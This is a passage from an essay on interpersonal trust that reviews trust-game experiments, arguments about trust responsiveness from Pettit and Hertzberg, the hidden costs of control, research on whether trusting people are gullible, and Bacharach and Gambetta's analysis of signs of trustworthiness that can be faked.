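The participants' feelings fit this explanation too. The best predictor of giving was how much more tense, anxious or guilty people expected to feel about keeping the money than about giving it. This explained 13% of the variation in their decisions, compared with 9% for their estimate of the stranger's honesty and 6% for the pleasant feelings they associated with giving. Most of the variation remained unexplained, so guilt is at most part of the explanation. How betrayed people expected to feel if the stranger kept everything did not predict their decisions.

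In another pair of studies, with 121 and 97 students, the researchers presented nearly the same payoffs as a trust game and as a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma in which both players chose at once. The students took the cooperative risk 63% and 56% of the time in the trust game, but only 31% and 36% of the time in the Prisoner's Dilemma. They were more pessimistic about their partners in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but this explained only some of the difference. Other people who read the instructions said the trust game reminded them of things like doing a favour, while the Prisoner's Dilemma reminded them of chess or poker.

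People in these experiments accept worse odds from a stranger than from a coin, but in Bohnet and Zeckhauser's they demand better odds from a person. This may be because the experiments asked different questions. Bohnet and Zeckhauser's subjects stated a minimum probability in advance, which doesn't turn anyone down, whereas someone who keeps her $5 is refusing a particular partner. If so, the norm of respect would affect the yes-or-no decision much more than the stated minimum. This is a conjecture, and the stakes also differed, since a betrayed sender lost $2 of her $10 in Bohnet and Zeckhauser's game and all of her $5 in the other.

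### Trust or politeness?

Whether the participants trusted the strangers depends on what counts as trust. Dunning and colleagues start from a common definition of trust as accepting vulnerability "based upon positive expectations" of another person. A participant who thinks the stranger will probably keep the money, but gives it because refusing would be rude, doesn't trust him by that definition, because she accepts the vulnerability without the positive expectation. Cogley would say the same, since the participant resembles the wife who entrusts her marriage to her husband without believing he will be faithful.

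Dunning and colleagues prefer to say that trust has cognitive, emotional and behavioural parts, which can occur separately. In one set of studies, 41% of those who gave the money said they did not want to or had mixed feelings, but only 18% were similarly doubtful about whether they *should* give it. This sounds more like obeying a social rule than trusting someone. It resembles the presumption Ullmann-Margalit describes, because the participants treat the stranger as honest without having concluded that he is.

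Still, participants who thought the stranger more likely to be honest gave more often, and more people gave when researchers raised their expectations. Some participants may therefore have trusted the stranger in the full sense while others were being polite, and handing over $5 looks the same in both cases.

These experiments are therefore weak evidence that people can trust without believing in benevolence. They are even weaker evidence about hostility, because a participant who put the chance of a stranger returning her money at 45% could still be certain that he wished her no harm.

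### Whether distrust is a separate dimension

Roy Lewicki, Daniel McAllister and Robert Bies argued in 1998 that trust and distrust are separate dimensions rather than opposite ends of one scale, so one person can strongly trust and strongly distrust another. For instance, a manager might rely on a salesman's charm with customers but check all his expense claims. If the dimensions are separate, evidence about what increases trust may not show what reduces distrust.

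In that example, the manager trusts the salesman with customers but distrusts him about money. Jones can accept this, since she denies only that we can both trust and distrust someone in the same matter. The train survivor is a better example, because she believes that the passengers are harmless but reacts to them as if they were dangerous. If a survey asked whether she thought they would hurt her and whether she felt threatened by them, her answers would seem to show trust and distrust in the same matter. But one answer may report a belief and the other a feeling, in which case the conflict gives no reason to think that a person can believe both that the passengers are harmless and that they are dangerous.

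Brain research has a similar problem. A 2021 review chapter, also called *Trust and Distrust*, concludes that the two are opposites in some respects but that each also has distinct social, cognitive and emotional features. In one study it cites, the response of the amygdala, a brain region involved in detecting threats, did not steadily rise or fall with how trustworthy a face looked. Another found that people need the amygdala for normal trust. Because the amygdala contributes to both trust and distrust, its involvement is not good evidence that they are separate systems.

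Trust and distrust could be opposites even if scientists found entirely separate brain regions for them. Different nerve fibres respond to warmth and cold, but a bath can't be both hotter and colder than the hand in it. Brain images could help explain why a person feels uneasy about someone she believes is harmless. They can't settle whether she trusts him, because researchers must decide which of her answers or actions count as trust before they know which images to compare.

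## What being trusted does to the other person

People who say that trust creates trust can mean that the trusted person comes to trust in return (reciprocal trust) or that being trusted makes him more likely to do what he is trusted to do (trust responsiveness). Either can happen without the other. Once the traveller's neighbour has her key, he might decide that she is very honest and still forget her orchids, or he might tend them carefully but be unwilling to leave her his own key.

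Falcone and Castelfranchi (2004), in *Trust Dynamics*, point out that trust can be a self-fulfilling prophecy or a self-defeating strategy, and that a truster can allow for this when she decides. In the first calculation with their formula, the traveller's degree of trust was 0.58 and her threshold was 0.65. Suppose she predicts that handing over the key will itself raise the neighbour's intention to do the watering from 0.8 to 0.9:

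0.9 × 0.9 × (0.9 × 0.9) ≈ 0.66

She can now rely on him, but only because she expects her trust to change him. If she instead expects him to take her confidence as a sign that she isn't fussy, and lowers her estimate of his persistence from 0.9 to 0.7, her degree of trust falls to about 0.45. Whether she can rely on him therefore depends largely on how her trust will affect him, and her strong wish for a holiday may bias her prediction.

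### How trust might lead to trust in return

Castelfranchi and Falcone describe several ways A's trust in B could lead B to trust A. In one, A's trust gives B power over A. During the fortnight the traveller is away, her neighbour could let her plants die if she treated him badly, so he can expect her to stay on good terms with him. This gives him a reason to count on her until she comes home, but Baier would not call the result trust, because the neighbour is relying on his ability to hurt her.

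Another route is through esteem. The traveller's decision suggests that she thinks the neighbour is honest and capable, so he warms to her. *Trust: nature and dynamics* (2011) similarly suggests that one person's dependence on another can increase the other's "benevolence" or responsibility. But the neighbour can wish her well without trusting her, just as a father may adore his son but not trust him to repay £20. To trust her, the neighbour would also have to conclude that she is trustworthy because he likes her, which the halo effect makes quite likely. In a thesis by Selin Erdil, which tested 135 pairs of students, being perceived as benevolent increased affect-based trust. Since research usually treats affect-based trust as mutual care, the students may have been returning warmth more than trust.

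The neighbour may also infer from the risk the traveller is taking that she is probably harmless, since someone who meant to harm him would hardly make her house vulnerable to him first. According to *Unrequited* (Graebner, Lumineau and Fudge Kamal, 2020), a study of manufacturers and suppliers called *Mutual and Exclusive* (McEvily and colleagues, 2017) found that the greater the hazards a buyer faced in the exchange, the more the supplier trusted the buyer and the less the buyer trusted the supplier. If that pattern is causal, one party's exposure to risk can reassure the other even when the exposed party has little trust. The neighbour might feel just as reassured if the traveller had no choice but to leave him the key.

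The last route relies on suspicion. People often assume that anyone who suspects everybody must be malicious herself, so a woman who shows no suspicion seems to mean well. Castelfranchi and Falcone call the inference from suspicion to malice risky, and an invented example shows why. Suppose one person in ten is malicious, and that 80% of malicious people and 40% of harmless people are suspicious of others. Then only 18% of suspicious people are malicious, so a suspicious person is still probably harmless. About 4% of unsuspicious people are malicious, so a lack of suspicion is mildly reassuring. It would be much weaker evidence if malicious people could fake it, as confidence tricksters do.

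The traveller's exposure and lack of suspicion are both evidence that she means the neighbour no harm, but neither is good evidence that she wishes him well. If he comes to trust her for these reasons, his trust is based on the weaker belief that she means no harm.

Castelfranchi and Falcone add that trusting someone can make that person suspicious of you. If a stranger at a station asks you to look after a bag of banknotes, you will probably question her motives. They also say that wariness can win trust. A tenant may trust a landlord more for checking his references, since the landlord presumably checked the other tenants' references too.

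### Whether trust between two parties usually matches

Serva, Fuller and Mayer (2005), in *The reciprocal nature of trust*, followed student teams over time as they worked on information systems, with one team managing a project and another developing the system. When one team took risks that depended on the other, the second team tended to see the first as more trustworthy, trust it more, and then take more risks itself. This order of events is what we would expect if trust produces trust, but it is harder to tell why the second team's trust grew. A team that lets another get on with the job makes itself vulnerable, but it also shows that it knows how to run a project, and the other team may have been responding to that competence.

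Research on firms gives less support to the idea that trust produces trust. Many researchers survey only one of two partner firms and assume that the other's trust is about the same. Graebner and colleagues gathered studies that had surveyed both. If trust reliably produced trust, firms that strongly trusted their partners should mostly have been strongly trusted in return. The table gives the correlation between the two sides' ratings.

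| Relationship | Correlation between the two sides' trust |
|---|---|
| Manufacturers and suppliers, trust between individuals | 0.01 |
| Wholesalers and retailers | 0.17 |
| Packaging firms and their customers | 0.27 |
| Manufacturers and suppliers, trust between firms | 0.35 |
| A logistics provider and its clients | 0.40 |
| Vendors and customers | 0.53 |
| Partners in joint ventures in China | 0.64 |
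| Japanese and US alliance partners, trust in credibility | 0.76 |
| Japanese and US alliance partners, trust in benevolence | 0.83 |

The range is wide partly because the researchers asked different questions. In the survey of joint ventures, managers rated statements about whether both parent companies trusted each other. Both sides were describing the same thing, so some agreement is to be expected. But the packaging survey also included a few such questions, and its correlation was not statistically significant.

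The highest figure, for trust in benevolence, fits the idea that goodwill arouses goodwill. But it comes from one study, and partners' levels of trust may also match because they share the same successes and quarrels. Time doesn't seem to make the two sides' trust more alike, since most of the relationships in the packaging survey had lasted more than 11 years. Firms can stay together for years only because changing partners is expensive.

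Case studies show how trust can remain one-sided. A 2009 study by Graebner, summarised by Graebner and colleagues, compared eight takeovers of entrepreneurial firms. The firms' leaders knew they would lose power after the sale, so they had screened out buyers they didn't trust. When talks began, most of them trusted their buyers, but most of the buyers distrusted them. During the negotiations, the sellers thought they were building a personal relationship while the buyers thought they were bargaining. The gap grew, and many of the people involved did not realise it was there.

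Most of Castelfranchi and Falcone's routes seem to have been open to these buyers, since the sellers were about to depend on them, thought well of them and did not suspect them. But the sellers also wanted a good price, which gave the buyers another explanation for the sellers' friendliness. The same can happen on a smaller scale if the neighbour knows the traveller has already asked everyone else on the street.

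Each side may also notice different things. Graebner and colleagues describe a joint venture in which Japanese managers lost trust in their British partner when they saw it using their technology in other parts of its business. The British managers didn't notice the loss of trust, and proudly pointed out how much they had learned from the Japanese.

*Normative trust as an equivalence relation* makes a different claim, that trust is symmetric when it functions as it *ought* to. It gives the example of someone who has long told a friend his secrets and hopes, with good reason, while the friend refuses to tell him any and openly distrusts him. Something has gone wrong in that friendship. But symmetry is a standard for friendship, not for trust in general. A patient trusts a surgeon to remove his appendix, and nothing is wrong if she never needs to trust him with anything. Even friends need not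 trust each other with the same things, since one may be good with secrets but hopeless with money.

### Pettit's argument from esteem

Trust responsiveness needs a different explanation, because the neighbour can treat the traveller better without forming any view of her trustworthiness. The philosopher Philip Pettit proposed one in 1995. Pelligra (2006), in *Trust Responsiveness*, explains that some of Pettit's reasons depend on traits the trustee already has. A loyal or virtuous person welcomes a chance to act in character, and a prudent one may want a long relationship with the truster. Pelligra thinks there is little new in the point about prudence, which resembles Hardin's encapsulated interest. Pettit's more original argument concerns the desire for other people's good opinion:

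1. People want others to think well of them.
2. When A openly relies on B, she shows that she thinks he is trustworthy.
3. B can enjoy that good opinion only by doing what she relies on him to do.
4. Her reliance therefore gives him a reason to do it that he did not have before.

If A can foresee how being trusted will affect the other person, she may have good reason to rely on someone whose honesty she doubts. Appiah (2017), in *Trust and Entrustment*, calls this a self-reinforcing cycle, and Pettit called it the cunning of trust.

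The cunning causes a problem for the argument's second step. Suppose the traveller thinks her neighbour is rather shifty, but gives him the key because she expects him to want her good opinion. If he works out that he doesn't have her good opinion, he no longer has anything to live up to, and the new reason disappears. So Pettit's mechanism can protect a calculating truster only as long as the trustee believes her trust reflects a good opinion of him. The problem doesn't arise if she already thinks fairly well of him and uses the mechanism only to settle her remaining doubts.

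Pettit considers the desire for esteem shameful. Pelligra thinks this is too harsh, because the desire ranges from vanity to a wish to deserve praise. He takes that distinction from David Hume and Adam Smith. Hume thought sympathy makes us see ourselves as others would, so we come to want our own approval as well as theirs.

This difference matters when the truster cannot see what the trustee does. A neighbour who only wants the traveller to think well of him will keep her plants alive, since she will see them when she gets home, but he may read her letters if she won't find out. A neighbour who wants to *deserve* her good opinion has a reason not to. The desire for esteem therefore protects the truster least when she cannot check on the trustee, which is when Baier says she most needs his goodwill.

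### Pedro's errand

The Finnish philosopher Lars Hertzberg thinks that accounts of trust pay too little attention to the person being trusted. The main example in his *On Being Trusted* is a scene from Luis Buñuel's 1950 film *Los olvidados*. Pedro, a boy from a brutal street gang in Mexico City, is in a juvenile rehabilitation programme. The principal sends him on an errand with a 50-peso note and tells him how important it is not to lose it. Pedro could run off with the money, but he means to deliver it. Just outside the gates, a member of his old gang robs him, and he is too ashamed to go back.

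If the principal had dropped the note by accident, Pedro would probably have pocketed it and thought it silly not to. The money and the chance of getting away with it would have been the same. Hertzberg thinks Pedro acted differently because he saw the principal treating him as someone who could choose to honour or betray his trust. The principal had no evidence that Pedro was honest and plenty that he wasn't.

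Hertzberg concludes from this that the weaker the truster's outside reasons for trusting someone, the greater the "obliging force" of the trust. If someone sends you on an errand merely because she considers you predictable, her trust gives you no additional reason not to disappoint her. If Pedro had thought that the principal was calculating the odds, he might have taken it as a challenge to outsmart the principal.

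This fits Pedro, but it seems too strong as a general rule. If an old friend trusts you with her savings because you have been honest for twenty years, she has excellent evidence, yet you would hardly feel freer to steal from her than from a stranger who trusted you on a whim. Hertzberg makes an exception for grounds that the trusted person has intentionally given through words or actions. This covers promises, but it less clearly covers a long record of ordinary honesty, which people don't build up in order to give others evidence. His point holds best for evidence that isn't about your honesty, such as knowing that you would go to prison if you stole.

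The principal's trust was probably what H.J.N. Horsburgh called therapeutic trust in 1960, the kind that parents show when they lend an unreliable teenager the car. Hertzberg says it could have helped Pedro only if Pedro saw it as genuine. Pelligra, by contrast, says that therapeutic trust requires the trusted person to know the reasons for it. In his example, from Victor Hugo's *Les Misérables*, Bishop Myriel gives the ex-convict Jean Valjean dinner and a bed, and Valjean steals the silver. When the police bring him back, the bishop vouches for him, lets him keep the silver, and tells him that he now belongs to good and not to evil. Valjean spends the rest of his life trying to be honest.

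The bishop is open about what he is trying to do, and it works, so therapeutic trust can survive disclosure. But what the truster discloses matters. Telling someone "I believe you can be honest" gives them a good opinion to live up to, while telling them "I don't think you are honest, but people tend to behave better when they feel trusted" probably doesn't. Hieronymi (2008), in *The Reasons of Trust*, notes that people sometimes trust to build up the other's self-esteem or to avoid hurting their feelings. Those are good reasons to hand Pedro the 50 pesos, but they are not evidence that he will deliver them.

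Hertzberg also thinks that trust obliges people by its meaning. If Pedro recognises that the principal trusts him, he would count some things as betraying that trust, so he can't be indifferent to it. This doesn't show that he will behave better, because he could still betray the trust and feel dreadful. Hertzberg's argument is about what someone must acknowledge to count as recognising trust. Experiments are needed to find out what people then do, which is what trust responsiveness is about.

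### Guilt and expectations

Economists have a simpler version of the idea that people don't want to let a truster down. They call it guilt aversion, a reluctance to disappoint what one thinks another person expects. In a trust game it looks like this:

receiver's satisfaction = money he keeps − *g* × shortfall

The shortfall is how much less the receiver returns than he thinks the sender expects, and *g* measures how much each unit of disappointment bothers him. Suppose the sender passes 5, the receiver gets 15, and he thinks she expects 7 back. Each unit he withholds below 7 gains him one unit of money but adds *g* units of guilt. If *g* is less than 1, he returns nothing, and if it is more than 1, he returns 7. If he thought she expected only 3, he would return no more than 3, however large *g* was.

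Guilt aversion does not require him to care what she thinks of him, so it can affect him even when nobody will ever know who he is. It also doesn't depend on why she expects the money, whereas on Hertzberg's view a confident sender who was relying only on the odds would have little claim on him. Guilt aversion implies that Pedro would have felt less obliged if the principal had said he was half expecting to lose the money.

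### What people do in trust games

In Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe's original experiment, 32 pairs played the game without knowing how others had played it. On average, senders passed $5.16 of their $10 and receivers returned $4.66, or 30% of the tripled money. The average sender therefore finished with $9.50, slightly less than if she had kept everything. Only about a third of the senders made a profit, although those who passed exactly $5 did well.

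*Trust games* (Johnson and Mislin, 2011) combined 162 versions of the experiment with more than 23,000 participants. On average, senders passed half of what they had, and receivers returned 37% of what was available to return. When the experimenter triples the money, a 37% return gives the sender about 1.11 units for each unit she passed, so in most places trusting a stranger in this game roughly breaks even. But returns varied with details such as how much the experimenter multiplied the money and whether people played both roles, so the 37% figure doesn't measure human trustworthiness in general.

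A receiver may return money because the sender trusted him, or because he would have shared it anyway. Cox (2004), in *How to identify trust and reciprocity*, separated these motives by having a different group play each of three games. The first was the ordinary trust game, and the second was the version in which the receiver cannot return anything. In the third, Cox gave players the sums that senders and receivers in the ordinary game had held after the first move. These receivers could send money back, but nobody had chosen to trust them.

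| | Average passed | Average returned |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary trust game | $5.97 | $4.94 |
| Receiver cannot return anything | $3.63 | |
| Sender made no choice | | $2.06 |

Senders passed $2.34 more when they could hope to get something back, and only this extra amount looks like trust. Receivers returned $2.88 more when the sender had chosen to pass them the money. This increase was 58% of what they returned in the ordinary game. They would apparently have given the other 42% anyway, out of generosity or a dislike of unequal shares. Neither motive depends on being trusted, so neither is what Pelligra means by trust responsiveness.

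Even the $2.88 doesn't measure the receiver's trust in the sender. The receiver moves last, so when he decides how much to send back, nothing he cares about depends on what the sender will do. He could think she is a crook and still return half the money out of fairness. To find out whether he trusts her, an experimenter would have to make him vulnerable to her, for instance by having the two swap roles and play again. Even then, he might pass her money to repay a favour. Lewicki, Tomlinson and Gillespie (2006), in *Models of Interpersonal Trust*, distinguish research that treats trust as a choice in a game from research that treats it as a psychological state. The receiver's payment isn't trust in either sense, since it is neither a risk taken in order to cooperate nor an expectation about the sender.

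### Whether receivers respond to trust or to kindness

The extra $2.88 could be due to gratitude. A sender who passes $6 has done the receiver a favour whether or not she trusts him, and people often return favours. To distinguish gratitude from trust responsiveness, researchers need to know what the receiver thinks the sender expected of him.

Dufwenberg and Gneezy (2000) examined this in *Measuring beliefs in an experimental lost wallet game*, one of the studies Pelligra cites in support of trust responsiveness. The first player could either take a sum of money or leave it and let the second player divide 20 guilders between them. The researchers varied this sum. It made no clear difference to how much second players returned, although gratitude should have led them to return more when the first player had given up more. Second players did return more when they thought the first player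 expected more.

Bacharach, Guerra and Zizzo (2007), in *The Self-Fulfilling Property of Trust*, tried to separate trust responsiveness from several rival explanations. They asked trusters how confident they were that the trustee would fulfil their trust. They then gave the trustee some evidence about this confidence, asked how confident she thought the truster was, and observed whether she fulfilled the trust. Trustees who believed the truster was more confident were more likely to fulfil the trust, and this held across games with different payoffs. Seeing the truster as kind or needy also mattered, but only when the trustee also believed the truster was confident.

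These results seem to favour guilt aversion or the desire for esteem over simple gratitude, but they share a weakness. An honest receiver may assume that everyone expects honesty, and a greedy one that everyone expects greed. Character would then explain both the belief and the behaviour, even if the belief had no effect. Giving receivers evidence of the truster's confidence reduces this problem but doesn't remove it if they interpret the evidence in their own way.

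In *Testing guilt aversion* (2010), Ellingsen, Johannesson and colleagues told receivers how much their partner had guessed they would give. The partners didn't know their guesses would be passed on, so they couldn't have used them as a bargaining tactic. The correlation between the guess and the receiver's behaviour was close to zero. This is strong evidence against the claim that people generally give what others expect, but weaker evidence against trust responsiveness in the wider sense, because a receiver could respond to being trusted without adjusting to the exact amount his partner hoped for.

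Promises raise the same difficulty. In *Promises and Partnership*, Charness and Dufwenberg (2006) found that 44% of trustees cooperated when they could not send the truster a message, and 67% did when they could. Many of the messages were promises. A promise raises the truster's expectations, so guilt aversion would explain the increase, but people may also keep promises simply because they made them. Hawley would expect the promise to matter in itself, because it creates the commitment that the truster relies on.

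The effect of being trusted is even harder to identify outside the laboratory. *Communication, trust and performance*, a Stanford working paper on teams whose members had different jobs and were often in different places, reports that high trust increased the performance of both the truster and the trustee. It also calls for studies over time. People who work well together have good reason to trust each other, so some of the trust may result from good performance. A manager who trusts an employee also usually gives him better tasks and more freedom, which could improve his work even if he didn't care about her opinion.

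The evidence for trust responsiveness is therefore moderately good, although nobody has settled which motive produces it. Cox's comparison shows that the sender's choice matters, but the evidence that receivers respond to how much the sender trusts them is more mixed.

### When trust backfires

Valjean's theft of the silver shows that trust can simply give someone an opportunity. The bishop had let him into his house without asking who he was, and Valjean robbed him that night. The Danish philosopher K.E. Løgstrup thought that trust places an unspoken demand on us to "take care of the life that trust puts in our hands" (quoted by the philosopher Irene McMullin). But the trustee's power over the truster, which creates this demand, also lets him ignore it. A trustee who already sees dealings with others as a contest may take trust as a sign that the truster is weak or foolish. On Castelfranchi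 and Falcone's account, the truster's dependence may reassure the trustee or tempt him, depending on what he wants from her.

A trustee may also see trust as manipulation. Hertzberg imagines a blackmail note that reads, "We trust you not to contact the police." The victim feels no obligation, and if she stays away from the police, she does so only to protect herself. Ordinary cases are less clear. A manager who says "I trust you to finish this by Monday" at five o'clock on Friday may be expressing confidence, or she may be making it awkward to refuse. If the employee thinks she is pressuring him, he has little reason to value her good opinion and may trust her less afterwards.

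Trust can be unwelcome even when it is sincere. A neighbour with a sick mother might water a traveller's plants faithfully for a fortnight and wish the traveller had asked somebody else. Baier recognised that trust can be forced on people. *Trust and Distrust*, a chapter in *The Routledge Handbook of Trust and Philosophy*, observes that both trust and reliance can burden the other person, which may be a reason not to rely on them. *Uneasy lies the head that bears the trust* (Baer and colleagues, 2015) studied London bus drivers. Drivers who felt that their supervisors trusted them were prouder, but they also felt they had more work and a reputation to protect, and this was associated with exhaustion.

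In close relationships, people can have the opposite problem and become too comfortable. If the neighbour is sure the traveller likes him, he may assume she won't mind a dead fern. Erdil found that affect-based trust made people complacent and led them to avoid conflict, which may lower standards of work. Affect-based trust also caused emotional strain, while cognition-based trust relieved it.

Damage to trust also depends on how each side explains what happened. Graebner and colleagues describe an alliance in which a large pharmaceutical firm hired a key scientist away from its small biotech partner. The large firm thought this was better than losing him from the alliance altogether, but the biotech firm's leaders saw it as a deliberate betrayal. Falcone and Castelfranchi argue more generally that success doesn't always increase trust and failure doesn't always reduce it, because people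 update their trust according to what they think caused the outcome. If the plants die in a heatwave even though the neighbour watered them every evening, the traveller may trust him more than before.

### How control changes effort

If trusting people can make them behave better, openly protecting oneself against them might make them behave worse. Falk and Kosfeld (2006) tested this in *The Hidden Costs of Control*. One player, the agent, had 120 points and chose how many to give up for the other, the principal, who received double that number. The principal could first set a minimum or leave the agent free to choose. A selfish agent would give only the minimum if there was one and nothing otherwise, so a principal who expected selfishness should always have set a minimum.

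Agents said what they would do in each case. The table shows how many points they gave up on average.

| Minimum the principal could impose | If the principal left them free | If the principal imposed it |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 25.1 | 12.2 |
| 10 points | 23.0 | 17.5 |

The minimum stopped the most selfish agents from giving nothing, but it made many of the others give less, and that loss outweighed the gain. When the principal imposed a minimum of 10, agents gave 5.5 points less on average, and since she received double what they gave, she received 11 fewer points. Most principals chose not to impose the minimum, so they seem to have anticipated something like this.

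Most of the agents who reacted badly to control said they saw it as a sign of distrust and a limit on their freedom. Another version of the experiment supports the distrust explanation. When the experimenters set the minimum of 10, agents gave more than when the principal had chosen it. The limit on their freedom was the same, but it no longer showed what the principal thought of them. This comparison is more informative than the agents' explanations, since people may not know why they gave less, and blaming the principal's distrust makes them look better.

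The size of the effect is uncertain. Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner (2012), in *Hidden costs of control*, repeated the experiment four times with minimums of 5 and 10. They again found that some agents reduced their effort in response to control, but the reduction was usually too small to leave the person imposing it worse off. Whether control is worthwhile probably depends on how many people would have done well without it. If most of the neighbours the traveller might ask would neglect her plants unless they had to send a daily photograph, she should require one, even though a conscientious neighbour might be offended. He would probably mind less if she required it of everyone who looked after her house.

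## How to trust without being exploited

A traveller who leaves her key with a neighbour and asks for no photographs may be a good judge of people, or she may be naive. People tend to think she is naive. The Japanese psychologist Toshio Yamagishi reports in *Trust and Social Intelligence* that he asked hundreds of students about two proverbs, one recommending distrust and the other trust. About two thirds thought that people who believe the distrustful proverb are smarter, and 54% thought they are more likely to succeed in life.

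### Whether trusting people are gullible

Yamagishi thinks the students are wrong, and the American psychologist Julian Rotter had reached a similar view earlier. In *Interpersonal trust, trustworthiness, and gullibility*, Rotter (1980) reviewed the existing research and argued that trust does not mean gullibility. He defined interpersonal trust as a general expectation that one can rely on what other people say and promise, which someone can have before learning anything about a particular person. A gullible person, by contrast, keeps believing someone despite signs of dishonesty.

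Yamagishi and his colleagues tested whether trusting people are also alert to signs of dishonesty. In an early experiment, participants read stories about a character who could act honestly or dishonestly. High trusters, who agree with statements such as "Most people are basically honest", initially expected more honesty than low trusters did. But when they read something that cast doubt on the character, they lowered their expectations more than low trusters did. Kikuchi, Watanabe and Yamagishi later found, in *Judgment Accuracy of Other's Trustworthiness and General Trust*, that after a brief conversation high trusters were better than low trusters at telling who had cooperated in a Prisoner's Dilemma.

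In *Not Pollyannas*, Carter and Weber (2010) first asked 46 business students to choose an interviewer for a firm that had been having trouble with dishonest applicants. All but seven chose a manager who was suspicious by nature over one who expected people to be trustworthy. Carter and Weber then showed 29 other participants eight videos of simulated job interviews. Four of the interviewees had told the truth, and four had told at least three substantial lies each, with $20 extra if the interviewer believed them. High trusters caught more of the liars, with a correlation of 0.54 between trust and success at spotting lies, but were not significantly better at recognising truthful applicants.

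Yamagishi's explanation is partly that people who take risks on others sometimes get hurt, and so learn to recognise a cheat. People who keep to themselves avoid being hurt but don't learn this. If the traveller never lends anyone her key, she will never find out that the man next door would have looked after it. It could also be that people who are good at reading others trust more because trusting is less risky for them. Carter and Weber acknowledge that their study can't separate these possibilities.

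Their study also had only 29 participants, so the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.75, and every participant judged the same four liars. A larger study by Hashimoto, Maeda and colleagues (2020), *The Association Between the Level of General Trust and the Judgment Accuracy*, found a weaker relationship. In it, 107 Japanese students received 500 yen each and could contribute any part of it to a group fund, which the experimenters doubled and shared out equally. The students then sat round a table and judged which of the others had contributed at least half. The correlation between trust and accuracy was 0.22, so trust accounted for about 5% of the variation in accuracy.

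The two studies' findings also conflict on what high trusters are good at. In the raw figures from Hashimoto and colleagues, high trusters were better at recognising generous students but not ungenerous ones, though recognising the ungenerous is what would protect them from exploitation. They were better at that too only after the researchers adjusted for personality, each student's tendency to call others cooperative and the number of cooperators in her group. Yamagishi and Kosugi (1999) found that high trusters were better at detecting cheats when people played anonymously, while socially anxious participants were better when the players could identify each other.

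The questionnaires may also be a poor measure of trust. Glaeser, Laibson and colleagues found in *Measuring Trust* that answers to standard survey questions about trust predicted whether people were trustworthy much better than whether they trusted others. Yamagishi's scale differs from those questions, but if it has the same flaw, high trusters may be honest people who assume that others are like them, and they need not have taken the risks they are supposed to have learned from.

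So there is little evidence that trusting people are easier to fool, and some evidence that they are harder to fool. But judging by these studies, a truster who relies on her impression of someone does little better than chance. The students in the group-fund experiment judged 55% of the others correctly. The classmates whom Yamagishi and Kosugi studied had known each other for months, yet overall they did no better than chance at telling who would cheat.

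### Signs that a hostile person can fake

One reason people are so bad at judging whom to trust is that dishonest people try to look honest. *Trust and the Performative Construction of Markets* (Beckert, 2005) describes an analysis of this problem by the economist Michael Bacharach and the sociologist Diego Gambetta. A truster cannot observe honesty or goodwill directly, so she infers them from signs such as a smile, a uniform or a steady gaze. She therefore has to decide both whether to trust the signs and whether to trust the person.

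On their account, a sign is safe from imitation if it meets two conditions:

1. An honest person can afford it, given what he gains if she trusts him.
2. A dishonest person cannot afford it, given what *he* gains if she trusts him.

The sign does not have to be expensive for everyone. Suppose the traveller advertises for a house-sitter. The job is worth £300 to an honest applicant and £5,000 to a burglar, who would empty the house. Both can easily act friendly, so a friendly manner doesn't help her tell them apart. Favouring an applicant who has spent £400 on a suit and a website would make things worse, because only the burglar would find that worthwhile. Beckert reports a similar point from the economist Partha Dasgupta, that dishonest people may invest more in looking trustworthy than honest people do.

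A refundable deposit of £6,000 works much better, because a burglar would forfeit more than he could steal, while an honest applicant gets the money back. But an honest applicant who doesn't have £6,000 loses the job. Other signs can exclude honest people too, as Gambetta found when he studied how taxi drivers decide which passengers are safe. According to Social Science Bites (2021), even Black drivers in New York would not pick up young Black people, who could not easily prove in a few seconds at the kerb that they were safe.

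*Strategic dynamics of social mimicry* (2013) presents a game model in which how often people fake a sign depends on how much their targets care about catching them, not on how much the fakers want to succeed. A simplified example shows why this could be true. Suppose a check costs £1, catches 80% of fakes and saves £100 each time it catches one. Checking is then worthwhile only if more than 1.25% of applicants are fakes. Above that rate, people would check and faking would stop being worthwhile, while below it, people would stop checking and faking would become attractive again. The rate should therefore settle at around 1.25%, whatever a successful fake is worth to the faker. This is some comfort to people who deal with many strangers, but the traveller has only one house and may meet the one fake in eighty.

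Costly signs also have a drawback even when they work. Przepiorka and Diekmann's *Temporal Embeddedness and Signals of Trustworthiness* reports an experiment in Oxford in which 172 people played trust games. Some trustees could expect several profitable rounds with a truster if they behaved well, while others would play only once. The truster did not know which kind she faced. In half of the games, the trustee could first buy a card for 0 to 20 units, and the truster saw how much he paid.

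Trustees with a future to protect spent more on cards, and trusters were more willing to trust someone who had bought an expensive one. Yet the cards didn't increase trust overall. When half of the trustees were long-term, the cards reduced it, because trusters became suspicious of anyone who bought a cheap one. Trusters earned slightly more when cards were available, but trustees lost more than trusters gained. One reason is that at least a third of the one-round trustees were honest anyway, so many trustees were paying to prove something that trusters could have partly assumed.

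The expensive cards were evidence that the trustee wanted the relationship to continue, which is Hardin's reason for trusting someone, but not that he felt any goodwill. The deposit isn't evidence of goodwill either, since a man who puts down £6,000 may not care about the traveller at all.

### Staged trust

Trusting someone can show good intentions, as when the traveller reassures her neighbour by giving him her key. By Bacharach and Gambetta's conditions, her trust is good evidence of her intentions only if someone who meant him harm would have too much to lose by doing the same.

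It is easy to pretend to be unsuspicious. Exposure to loss is harder to fake, but a trickster can do it by risking something that only looks valuable. Suppose a man at a station asks a student to look after a locked case that he says is full of banknotes, and wants £200 from her as security. He appears to be trusting her with a fortune, but the case contains newspaper, and if she ran off with it he would keep her £200.

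The strength of the evidence depends on how much the truster would lose if the other person let her down, and on whether the other person can tell. The neighbour has been inside the traveller's house and knows that she lives there, so he can see that the risk is real. The student can't see into the case to check. Even a real risk is weak evidence if it is small compared with what the truster could gain later. A swindler who lends his victim £100 without a receipt could lose the £100, but that risk is worth taking if he is after her pension.

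### What a good record shows

Single gestures are easy to fake, so a sensible person might prefer to watch what someone does over time. How much she learns depends on how often a hostile person would have behaved the same way.

Suppose the traveller thinks there is a 0.2 chance that a new neighbour is hostile. She assumes that a well-meaning neighbour always cooperates. Over the spring she asks him for five small favours, and he does all five. If a hostile neighbour would do each favour half the time, the chance that he would do all five is 0.5⁵, or about 0.031. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the neighbour is hostile is now

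(0.2 × 0.031) / (0.2 × 0.031 + 0.8 × 1) ≈ 0.008

But a hostile neighbour who wants something bigger later may take care to be helpful. If he would do each favour 90% of the time, he would do all five with a probability of about 0.59, and the chance that her neighbour is hostile falls only from 0.2 to about 0.13. She would need 31 favours in a row to get that chance below 0.01. If a hostile neighbour would always do small favours, the chance stays at 0.2 however many he does.

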